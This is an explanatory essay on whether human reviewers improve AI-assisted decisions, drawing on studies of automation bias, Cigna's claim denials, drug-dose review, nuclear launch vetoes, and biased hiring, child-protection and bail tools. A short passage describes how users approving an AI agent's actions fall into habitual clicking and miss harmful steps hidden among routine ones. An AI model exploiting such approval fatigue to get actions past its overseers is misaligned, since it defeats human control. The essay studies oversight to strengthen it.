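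Automation bias is not always so strong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The risk per wrong suggestion is higher, because the AI's advice was right in some of the 560. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers couldn't distinguish doctors' notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it. The doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot, but this result doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

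Reviewers also tend to miss rare errors, even if they have no particular faith in machines. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump, a task meant to simulate wartime radar work. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

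A reviewer who reads six files an hour encounters an error about twice a day with the lender's first system and about once a week with the better one. Agreeing with the better system is nearly always correct, and she gets used to doing so. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people who had come to rely on an AI that gave direct answers became less able to detect even obvious errors when it later went wrong.

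Reviewers also miss errors because they would have made the same ones. Without AI, the pathologists in the lung trial were right 83 per cent of the time, but on the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, they were right without it in only 34, or 28 per cent. The slides the AI got wrong were often hard for the pathologists too, so a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors she will catch. The AI's advice then turned 12 of those 34 correct readings into wrong ones, so automation bias was the smaller problem in this trial. Training pathologists to distrust the AI could have prevented at most those 12 errors, and would probably have caused many more among the 5,144 readings where the AI was right.

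Copying a system's bias against a group is another shared mistake, and it needs experiments of its own.

Time pressure should make these problems worse, though the experimental evidence is thin. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a time limit didn't make the experts give in to wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they did. Real offices can give reviewers much less time per case than an ethics committee would allow in an experiment.

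### What a reviewer can do in 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were on its list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, a Cigna doctor had to sign off on the denial. PxDx was much simpler than the medical AI above, but the doctors were in the same position as the lender's reviewers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

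That is about 100 hours of review in total, whereas ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours. ProPublica reported that, according to a doctor who used to work there, a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds. Nobody can read a medical record at that speed, and former employees said the doctors never saw one. In the formula, d and f are then both close to zero, so the error rate after review is e. Although the doctors' signatures were on the letters, their review would make the decisions neither better nor worse.

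Nobody outside the company knows how high e was. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the design, said the system only identified claims that the company had a right to deny. If the list was good, checking one code against another hardly needs a doctor, but some denials did need one. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found that the test had been necessary. The patient was a physician and unusually persistent. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal.

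Cigna disputes this account. The company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a proposed class action that patients brought in California. It said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial, and that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits at the end of March 2025, Bloomberg Government reported in *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed some of them to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

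In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed that the patients ask for class status by 29 October 2026. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether the doctors' role counted as review may be a year or more away.

### When one miss is a catastrophe

For the lender, a missed error and a needless override cost roughly the same. For a hospital whose AI proposes drug doses, they don't. Let M be the cost of missing an error and S the cost of a needless stop. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review pays if e × d × M is greater than (1 − e) × f × S, or:

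M/S > (1 − e)f / (ed)

Suppose one proposed dose in 100,000 would kill the patient, and the pharmacist who checks the doses has the same d of 60 per cent and f of 2 per cent as before. In 100,000 orders she stops about 2,000 safe ones and has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the fatal one, so review adds far more mistakes than it prevents. Leaving aside the time she spends reading, it is still worthwhile if a death is more than about 3,300 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop means a phone call and a ten-minute delay, 3,300 of them take about 550 hours, which is a small loss compared with a life. Reading the orders takes longer. At a minute each, she reads for nearly 2,800 hours per life saved, or well over a year of full-time work, though many hospitals would still think that worthwhile.

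The result holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about attention. If the rarity of these errors lowers d to 10 per cent, the ratio rises to 20,000, and a death is surely worse than 20,000 short delays. The result is more sensitive to the harm caused by stopping. If one needless stop in 3,300 kills a patient who urgently needed the drug, those deaths cancel the original benefit.

Review can be clearly worthwhile and still leave a great deal of risk. If the hospital's system is part of a national one that issues a million orders a year, ten of those orders are fatal without review and four are fatal with it. Saving six lives a year is a strong reason to keep the pharmacists, but with four deaths a year the system still isn't safe.

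Now suppose an AI proposes only fifty such dangerous actions a year, with the same error rate. Review lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 5,000. The reviewer can also spend a day on each proposal and ask a colleague, which should raise d above 60 per cent. The case for a veto is stronger when there are few actions, the reviewer has plenty of time, and the harm can't be undone.

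The danger must also be visible in the proposal. A pharmacist who knows the drug can spot a tenfold overdose, but a test that the AI failed to order is much harder to notice because there is no order to veto. In medicine, Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the AI system, and more than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. They warn that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one. A reviewer can add what is missing only if she works out the case for herself, which takes far longer than approving or rejecting a proposal.

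A famous human veto took place in a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

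Unlike the pathologists in the lung trial, Petrov could check the alarm against a second source of evidence and his knowledge of how wars start. The alarm was also a rare event that demanded his whole attention, unlike one of the thousands of files a reviewer might see in a month. But he had only minutes, and by his own later account he was far from certain. He couldn't have launched anything himself, so his superiors might have stopped the mistake even if he had passed the alarm on. We can also learn little about d from one success, and Petrov thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

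Governments seem to have drawn the lesson that a human should stay in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The case for a human veto is especially strong for a nuclear launch, which is rare, irreversible and impossible to mistake for a routine action. Some strategists would reply that a needless veto could stop a country from answering a real attack. But a country with missile submarines at sea can wait and retaliate later, and it can't recall a missile fired by mistake.

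The weak point of human review is time, because a leader may have only minutes to decide. If AI has put together the warning on her screen, she is also looking at evidence that the AI selected. A person who decides alone from a single automated warning can veto it but has little evidence to base the veto on, which is why the word "informing" in the 2022 pledge is important.

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands, changing files and sending messages, and many ask the user for approval before they act. A user can usefully veto a single, plainly worded request to delete a company's customer records. But if she gets two hundred requests a day, she will soon click "yes" out of habit, and the deletion may arrive between two requests to rename a file. Several steps that each look harmless can also cause harm together. The user is more likely to read requests carefully if the agent asks only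 before actions she can't undo. That works only if somebody has sorted the actions correctly, and she still can't keep up with an agent that works faster than she can read.

Human review is easier to justify against catastrophes than against everyday errors, but harder to rely on. In loan decisions, it reduces mistakes only while the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate, and more systems will fall below that rate as they improve, unless reviewers bring information of their own. Where an error could be a fatal dose, a reviewer can be worth employing even if most of her objections are wrong. But she may review orders for years before seeing a fatal one, and she may miss it. The hospital should keep her and also fit pumps that cannot deliver more than the maximum dose, no matter who approved it.

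## In experiments, do reviewers correct a biased AI or copy it?

Suppose the lender's AI system recommends approval for 70 per cent of creditworthy men but 50 per cent of creditworthy women. Reviewers correct this bias if they overturn a larger share of the wrongful refusals of women than of men, and copy it if they confirm every recommendation. They can also reduce the bias without noticing it, by paying little attention to the recommendations.

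Dilution is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of recommended applicants whom a reviewer approves, and q the share of rejected applicants whom she approves anyway. If p and q are the same for men and women, then:

gap after review = (p − q) × gap before review

A reviewer who always agrees with the AI has p = 1 and q = 0, so the whole gap of 20 percentage points remains. A reviewer who approves 55 per cent of the recommended applicants and 45 per cent of the rejected ones leaves a gap of only 2 points. But she also ignores nearly all the useful information in the recommendations, so unless she judges credit well herself, she will refuse many applicants who would have repaid.

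To find out which of these happens, researchers have to vary the AI's bias on purpose and watch what people do with it.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with people who hire or lend for a living. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for a job. They also decided how much they would repay if someone gave them a loan. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points on a loan of 100 that had grown to 300.

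The team trained two kinds of AI on these results. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each made twelve choices between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. They earned more if the applicant they picked did more sums or repaid more. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each trait. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

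The warning made no measurable difference. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, although the team had predicted they would follow the fair one more. Afterwards, users of the two AIs rated them about equally fair.

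Ignoring the AI cost the professionals money. Bankers with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while the AI's own picks repaid 120. With the fair AI the figures were 107 and 115. (The team had no separate test data, so these results may flatter both models.)

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, in their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They say they did not observe automation bias. The Commission's news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), could easily give the opposite impression, because it reports that people were equally likely to follow either AI but leaves out how rarely they followed either.

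These reviewers look much like the diluting reviewer in the loan example. They gave little weight to good and bad advice alike, rather than picking out the discriminatory recommendations and rejecting them.

Even so, the advice affected how each group fared. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women. According to the conference paper and the full report's summary, the generic AI turned that preference into discrimination against women. In the report's detailed results, however, both AIs reduced the disadvantage to men, and the generic AI's grades for gender had only a marginal influence. The reversal was clearest among male reviewers, who favoured women when they chose alone but men when they had the generic AI.

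The result for nationality is firmer. Reviewers with the generic AI chose fewer Italians, though the report is inconsistent about whether this AI had more effect on German or Italian reviewers. The fair AI took no account of nationality, but German reviewers who used it still chose fewer Italians. A fair AI therefore doesn't guarantee fair decisions if reviewers have preferences of their own.

### Loyalty to the employer

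The team then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally saw their job as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of the company's strategy. One German banker asked whether he was supposed to take the candidate's side or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

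Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but the conflict they describe exists wherever the deployer employs the reviewer. She has to question a system her employer chose, perhaps because it picks profitable customers, and she may have no instructions to put fairness first. Loyalty doesn't fully explain what happened in the experiment, though, because the professionals mostly didn't follow the AI even when doing so would have produced better results for the imaginary employer.

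### Shortlists with a racial preference

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people copied the AI much more closely. They recruited people in the United States online and asked each to pick candidates for interview in four scenarios. After exclusions, 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios remained. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, eight of them low-status and badly paid, such as housekeeper, and eight high-status and well paid, such as construction manager.

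In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. Two candidates were qualified White men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, with a CV written for a different occupation. The researchers used names and memberships, such as a post in a student association, to signal race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group got two places.

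Participants had no AI in the first scenario and saw simulated AI recommendations in the other three. A neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI favoured one group less consistently, at rates based on tests of three real language models. For some participants, the severe bias matched the stereotype that White men belong in high-status jobs, and for others the researchers reversed the bias. The researchers did not tell participants that the AI was biased.

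The table shows how often White candidates got two of the three places, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
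| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with the neutral AI, participants showed no significant preference. When the AI was moderately biased, they matched it closely. For high-status jobs, for example, the AI that leaned towards White candidates favoured them about 74 per cent of the time, and the participants 75 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure means that each White candidate had a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55 per cent chance. It isn't the share of interviews that went to White candidates, because the design always left at least one place for the other group. With no bias, everyone would have had a 75 per cent chance, so the others were still at a very large disadvantage despite having CVs that were just as good.

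With severe bias, the participants fell 9 to 15 points short of full agreement with the AI. This difference is statistically significant but weak evidence of resistance, because when an AI recommends the same group every time, careless or random choices can only lower agreement.

### What the 13 per cent means

About half the participants took an implicit association test before they saw the CVs, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures by race and social status. In theory, people sort faster when a pairing matches an association they already have. Some employers use such tests in training about unconscious bias.

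Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black candidates was 13 per cent higher, and the preference for Hispanic candidates rose by almost as much. For Asian candidates, the main change was that participants preferred them less for low-status jobs.

The evidence for this easy remedy is weak. The order of the tasks and the status of the job had a significant effect in combination, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The estimate also pools scenarios with and without a biased AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped anyone resist the AI in particular. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices either. If anything helped, it was probably the reminder about stereotypes, which participants had received only minutes earlier. A recruiter who took the test months ago may have forgotten that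 reminder.

### How bias passes from the AI to the reviewer

One likely mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from a number or suggestion and adjust it too little. Before his survey of oversight policies, Green studied this with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 laypeople to estimate the chance that real defendants, if released before trial, would be arrested again or miss their court date. Some participants also saw a computer's risk score. For each defendant, the researchers calculated how far the score had moved people:

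influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate of people who didn't see the score, t is the average estimate of those who did, and r is the score. If people estimate 40 per cent without the score, the score is 50 per cent, and those who see it estimate 46 per cent, its influence is 0.6. The average influence measured was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement. About half of those who described their method said they used the score as a baseline.

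The score took no account of race, but its influence differed by race. When it was higher than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. When it was lower, there was no such difference. The absolute effect was small, with the higher scores raising the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White ones. Some of the difference arose because participants reacted again to previous convictions that the score already reflected, and the Black defendants had more of them on average.

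Seeing a risk score can also lead people to give risk more weight in their decisions. Green and Chen (2021) found this effect in a larger experiment with 2,140 laypeople, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. A judge deciding on release has to weigh the risk against the harm of locking up someone whom no court has convicted, but the score measures only the risk. If one group has higher scores on average, giving risk more weight widens the gap between groups, even if every score is accurate. In the loan office, a reviewer who sees "14 per cent" may think harder about default than about what a refusal would do to the applicant.

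The hiring experiment gave people another reason to follow the AI. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants who looked for a fault in the recommended ones found none. Using the AI as a tie-breaker was reasonable in any single scenario, and it produced discrimination only because the ties always broke the same way. The design did push people to follow the AI to some extent, but real shortlists are also full of near-ties, where an employer can discriminate without choosing anyone who is obviously worse.

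This may partly explain why the two main experiments gave such different results. Compared with a coin toss, the European professionals moved about 5 points towards the AI, and the American participants moved up to about 40. The European applicants differed in education, income and other ways, so a reviewer who disliked a recommendation could find something to support her objection. The professionals had also stated their own preferences before they saw the AI's, and they knew what kind of AI they had. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

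A third possible mechanism is selective acceptance, in which people take advice that fits their existing beliefs and reject the rest. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which police officers put more trust in AI recommendations that matched their professional judgement. They see the same pattern in their own results, but it has a simpler explanation. If an AI that favours men pushes every reviewer equally towards men, reviewers who already prefer men will agree with it more often, even though it has persuaded them no more than anyone else. Consistent with this, reviewers' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. This also counts against a worry that prejudiced reviewers would use a fair AI's accurate grades to discriminate more precisely.

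The American results fit selective acceptance even less well. Participants followed the severely biased AI about as closely when it went against racial stereotypes as when it matched them. Neither their implicit associations nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped predict their choices. These participants copied biases they probably didn't share, though selective acceptance may well matter among experienced officials with strong opinions.

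### Noticing the bias

A reviewer can't correct a bias deliberately if she doesn't notice it, and moderate bias is hard to notice. In the hiring experiment, each participant saw only one scenario with the moderately biased AI, and nobody can recognise a 75 per cent lean from a single shortlist. Even 25 cases may be too few. After assessing that many defendants, participants in *Disparate Interactions* rated the score's fairness, and their ratings had no significant relationship with the difference between its error rates for Black and White defendants.

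Some people resist a biased AI when they notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which participants relied less on an AI's recommendations once they saw that it favoured German or Turkish candidates. Wilson and colleagues found signs of this in their own data too. Among participants who said the AI's advice was unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by only 4 per cent on average when it followed the familiar stereotype, but by 49 per cent when it went the other way. They may have been on guard against the kind of discrimination they had heard of and missed the same thing in reverse. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. If it holds up, training that covers only well-known stereotypes will leave reviewers open to unfamiliar biases.

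The warning in the European experiment made no difference, even though the reviewers could also see how much weight the generic AI gave to gender and nationality. Perhaps they forgot the warning, didn't believe it, or thought gender and nationality were fair to consider when guessing how many sums somebody would do.

### From an online task to an office

Experiments like these can show whether reviewers are copying the AI, which a company's records can't. If a recruiter agrees with the AI 90 per cent of the time, she may be copying it, but they may also have picked the same strong candidates independently, or share a bias. The records don't show what she would have chosen if the AI had recommended somebody else. In the hiring experiment, the candidates were equally good and the researchers assigned the direction of the AI's bias at random. Reversing it cut the share of shortlists for high-status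 jobs with a White majority from 90 per cent to 9. Neither the candidates' merits nor the participants' own biases can explain a swing of that size, so the recommendations must have caused it.

The size of the effect in a real office is much less certain. The participants were anonymous and had little to lose, and some weren't paying attention. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios (15 per cent) because participants chose the obviously unqualified candidate. But the time limit of about a minute per qualified CV was meant to match real screening, and participants with hiring experience didn't behave noticeably differently from the others.

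The European team did recruit professionals, many with more than five years in the job, but experience assessing borrowers or job applicants doesn't help much in predicting how fast a stranger can add. The professionals did about as well as if they had picked at random. They might be better at correcting a biased AI in their own field, where they know what a good candidate looks like.

Accountability could make reviewers copy the AI less or more. A recruiter who may have to defend her shortlist to a tribunal has a reason to read more carefully, but if her manager asks for an explanation only when she overrides the AI, she also has a reason to agree with it. Neither experiment tested the effect of accountability, and neither followed people for months, during which a reviewer might notice the AI's bias or get used to clicking "agree".

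The simulated AI is less of a problem than it seems. No sensible employer would knowingly use a system that recommends only White men for management jobs, so the 90 per cent figure is best read as a limit on how far people will follow a biased AI. The moderate bias is more realistic because it came from real models, although these are now old and current systems may be biased in other ways. The result for moderate bias is also more worrying, since participants reproduced that bias almost exactly.

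Some evidence from actual hiring points the other way. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a recruitment platform and found that human recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. But recruiters who search a database of CVs themselves have no AI recommendation to copy.

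## What happens to group disparities when professionals have the final say?

Some of the best field evidence that professionals can narrow a group disparity comes from child protection. When someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be in danger, social workers often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate the family. An investigation can save a child, but it is intrusive and sometimes traumatic. American agencies investigate Black families more often than others. Several agencies now show their staff an AI risk score and leave the decision to them.

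### Social workers in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to discuss the latest reports and had to agree unanimously on what to do. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. For the rest, the team worked as before. The score mostly summarised the family's past contact with the agency. It did not use race or the new allegation, so the team always had important information that the score left out.

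Children in the families with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, and that drop was statistically significant (p = 0.046), though the researchers had preregistered only the six components, not the index.

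The teams achieved this without obeying the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of children whether or not they saw it, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. But they chose better which children to investigate when they had the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent, and the children whom the teams left alone later came to less harm. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the teams could pay more attention to the new allegation because the score saved them from having to piece together the family's history.

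Without the score, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children, even after the researchers adjusted for predicted risk. Among children with scores below the median, the gap was 60 percentage points. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no increase in harm to them. But only 170 of the children were Black, less than 4 per cent of the sample, and the smallest group in this comparison had about two dozen children. An effect this large, measured in so few children, would probably be smaller in a larger sample.

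The results for health are weaker still. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children all had more of the worrying hospital visits than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller when teams could see the score, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills dropped it after tracing it to an error in how the statistical software handled the test.

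The trial also randomised access to the score, comparing teams that had it with teams that didn't. This shows what a score adds to professional judgement, but to assess human review we need to know what the professionals add to the score. That would require a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which state law ruled out. A clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, requires an investigation even if the family has no history and the child's score is low.

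Grimon and Mills therefore simulated such a rule. They ranked the children in the group without scores by predicted risk and counted the top 30 per cent as investigated. This rule produced larger gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the teams that could see the score did, though some of these differences are imprecisely estimated. It also selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams without scores did.

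The simulation needs few assumptions because it only counts who scores above the cutoff. But the rule is a weak comparison for the teams. The county designed the score to supplement their discussion and deliberately limited its inputs. An agency that wanted to automate the decision would presumably build a system that also used the allegation. The teams may well have been fairer than this algorithm, but that doesn't show they were fairer than the best one available.

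### A hotline in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a similar tool in August 2016. A caseworker gathers the facts and makes a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then sees both the recommendation and the score and decides whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared about two years of these decisions with a simple rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. Under the rule, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher under the staff's decisions.

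After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in an *Extended Analysis*. Following the rule would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The staff investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. Part of the difference arises because the staff investigated fewer children overall, which tends to shrink a gap measured in points, but the ratio of the two rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16.

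The staff may have diluted the tool's disparity rather than corrected it, as the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment seem to have done. If they had investigated 63 per cent of the high-scoring children and 23 per cent of the others, regardless of race, they would have investigated 50.2 per cent of Black children and 43.0 per cent of white children, almost exactly the real figures. This doesn't prove that they treated both groups alike at each score, but it shows that the hotline staff could have reduced the disparity without noticing it.

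The interviews are consistent with this. In a blog post on the research, GroupLens (2022), a University of Minnesota lab, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison term ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The tool, however, counted criminal history. If Black parents in the county had more old convictions on file, staff who ignored those convictions would have narrowed the gap while thinking only about the child.

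The loss of accuracy that usually comes with dilution isn't visible here. In the first analysis the tool was more accurate than the staff (51.0 per cent against 46.5), but with the new data the staff were slightly more accurate (50.4 per cent against 48.4). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also warn that these figures measure the staff's accuracy against outcomes the tool was built to predict, such as a later foster placement, when the staff were trying to decide something else.

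Staff at this same hotline overruled many of the scores that a technical fault had distorted. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so staff did not have to protect many families from absurd results, but they were clearly not just copying the scores.

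This resistance may depend on the staff's experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that hotline workers who had made such decisions before their agency introduced a tool followed its scores less closely than newer colleagues did. Turnover in this work is high, so after ten years an office may have nobody left who learned to judge a call without a score.

Before the county had a tool, staff investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points that has hardly changed since. Nearly all of the celebrated reduction is measured against a rule that the county never used. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities. Rittenhouse (2026), by contrast, finds that its introduction narrowed the gap between Black and white children in both investigations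 and removals from home. On either account, the staff's final say kept the gap from growing wider than it was before the tool.

### Recruiters in Denmark

The Danish study mentioned earlier, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, covers far more decisions, drawn from 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and typically contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip. The study divides the share of women in the database who were selected by the share of men who were selected, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment and a lower ratio means women were selected at a lower rate than men.

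If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who skipped the AI's list had a ratio of 0.813, and those who checked it and then did their own search had a ratio of 0.854.

The difference between the two groups of recruiters may have nothing to do with the AI. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The ratio compares the people selected with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so a vacancy for a plumber would tend to produce a low ratio even if the recruiter treated every plumber alike. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs in male trades, that alone could explain the 0.041 gap.

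Comparing recruiters with the AI on the same vacancies is safer. Where recruiters did check the list, the AI's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710. The candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, and those they found afterwards by searching had a ratio of 0.876. Both the recruiters' choices from the list and their own searches shifted the selection in women's favour.

The recruiters did this without knowing who was a woman. Jobindex hides names, photos, birth dates and gender, though a CV can still give clues. The recruiters and the AI probably disagreed about what made someone suitable, and the recruiters' criteria happened to favour men less. The AI may also have learned from an earlier period, when recruiters could still see names and photos, and so repeated biases that Jobindex has since prevented recruiters from acting on. The researchers suggest that recruiters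 may have been aiming for a diverse list, consciously or not, but they had little chance to balance the list by gender when they couldn't see it.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Cheng and colleagues contrast their findings with Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky. A reform there gave judges default recommendations based on risk scores, with lenient defaults for people at low or moderate risk. Judges were free to depart from these, and they imposed harsher terms on Black defendants more often than on similar white ones. The resulting decisions were more unequal than both the recommendations and the judges' decisions before the reform. The tool also did not increase the overall number of releases, according to Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023).

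De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the gap grew for two reasons. Individual judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties generally followed the recommendations more closely. The second can create a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants the same. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges follow 80 per cent of the recommendations to release. Another has 500 of each, and its judges follow 50 per cent. Across both counties, 69 per cent of the white defendants go free and 55 per cent of the Black defendants do.

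In Virginia, judges' discretion helped young defendants but hurt Black defendants. The state introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts, report that judges departed from the advice towards longer sentences for Black defendants and shorter sentences for young ones. Youth raises a person's score because young people reoffend more, but many judges evidently saw it as a reason for mercy. Pruss notes that young defendants would have served longer sentences if judges had followed the score.

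A judge in Virginia may know things about two defendants with the same score that justify different sentences, so the racial difference isn't necessarily all bias, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it may reflect prejudice against an out-group. The leniency towards young defendants is hard to classify as an error, because it made sentences follow predicted risk less closely but arguably made them fairer.

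### When the score changes little

In other places, the professionals' decisions barely depend on the AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in a court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges with access to the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as judges without it, and this held for both sexes and across racial groups. Grimon and Mills add that the trial evaluated only one judge, so we can't learn much from it about judges in general. The review also cites a survey of 21 articles that found little evidence that such tools affect racial groups differently, and a shortage of good studies.

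Pruss interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool introduced in 2020 and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. One called it "a non-thing." After years of public criticism, the state had reduced the display to a small box that either suggested getting more information or showed "NA". The suggestion usually meant ordering a report on the defendant, and counties already had their own customs about when to do that. Critics had warned that the tool would make sentencing more racist, but if judges don't use it, it can't do much to increase or reduce racial disparities.

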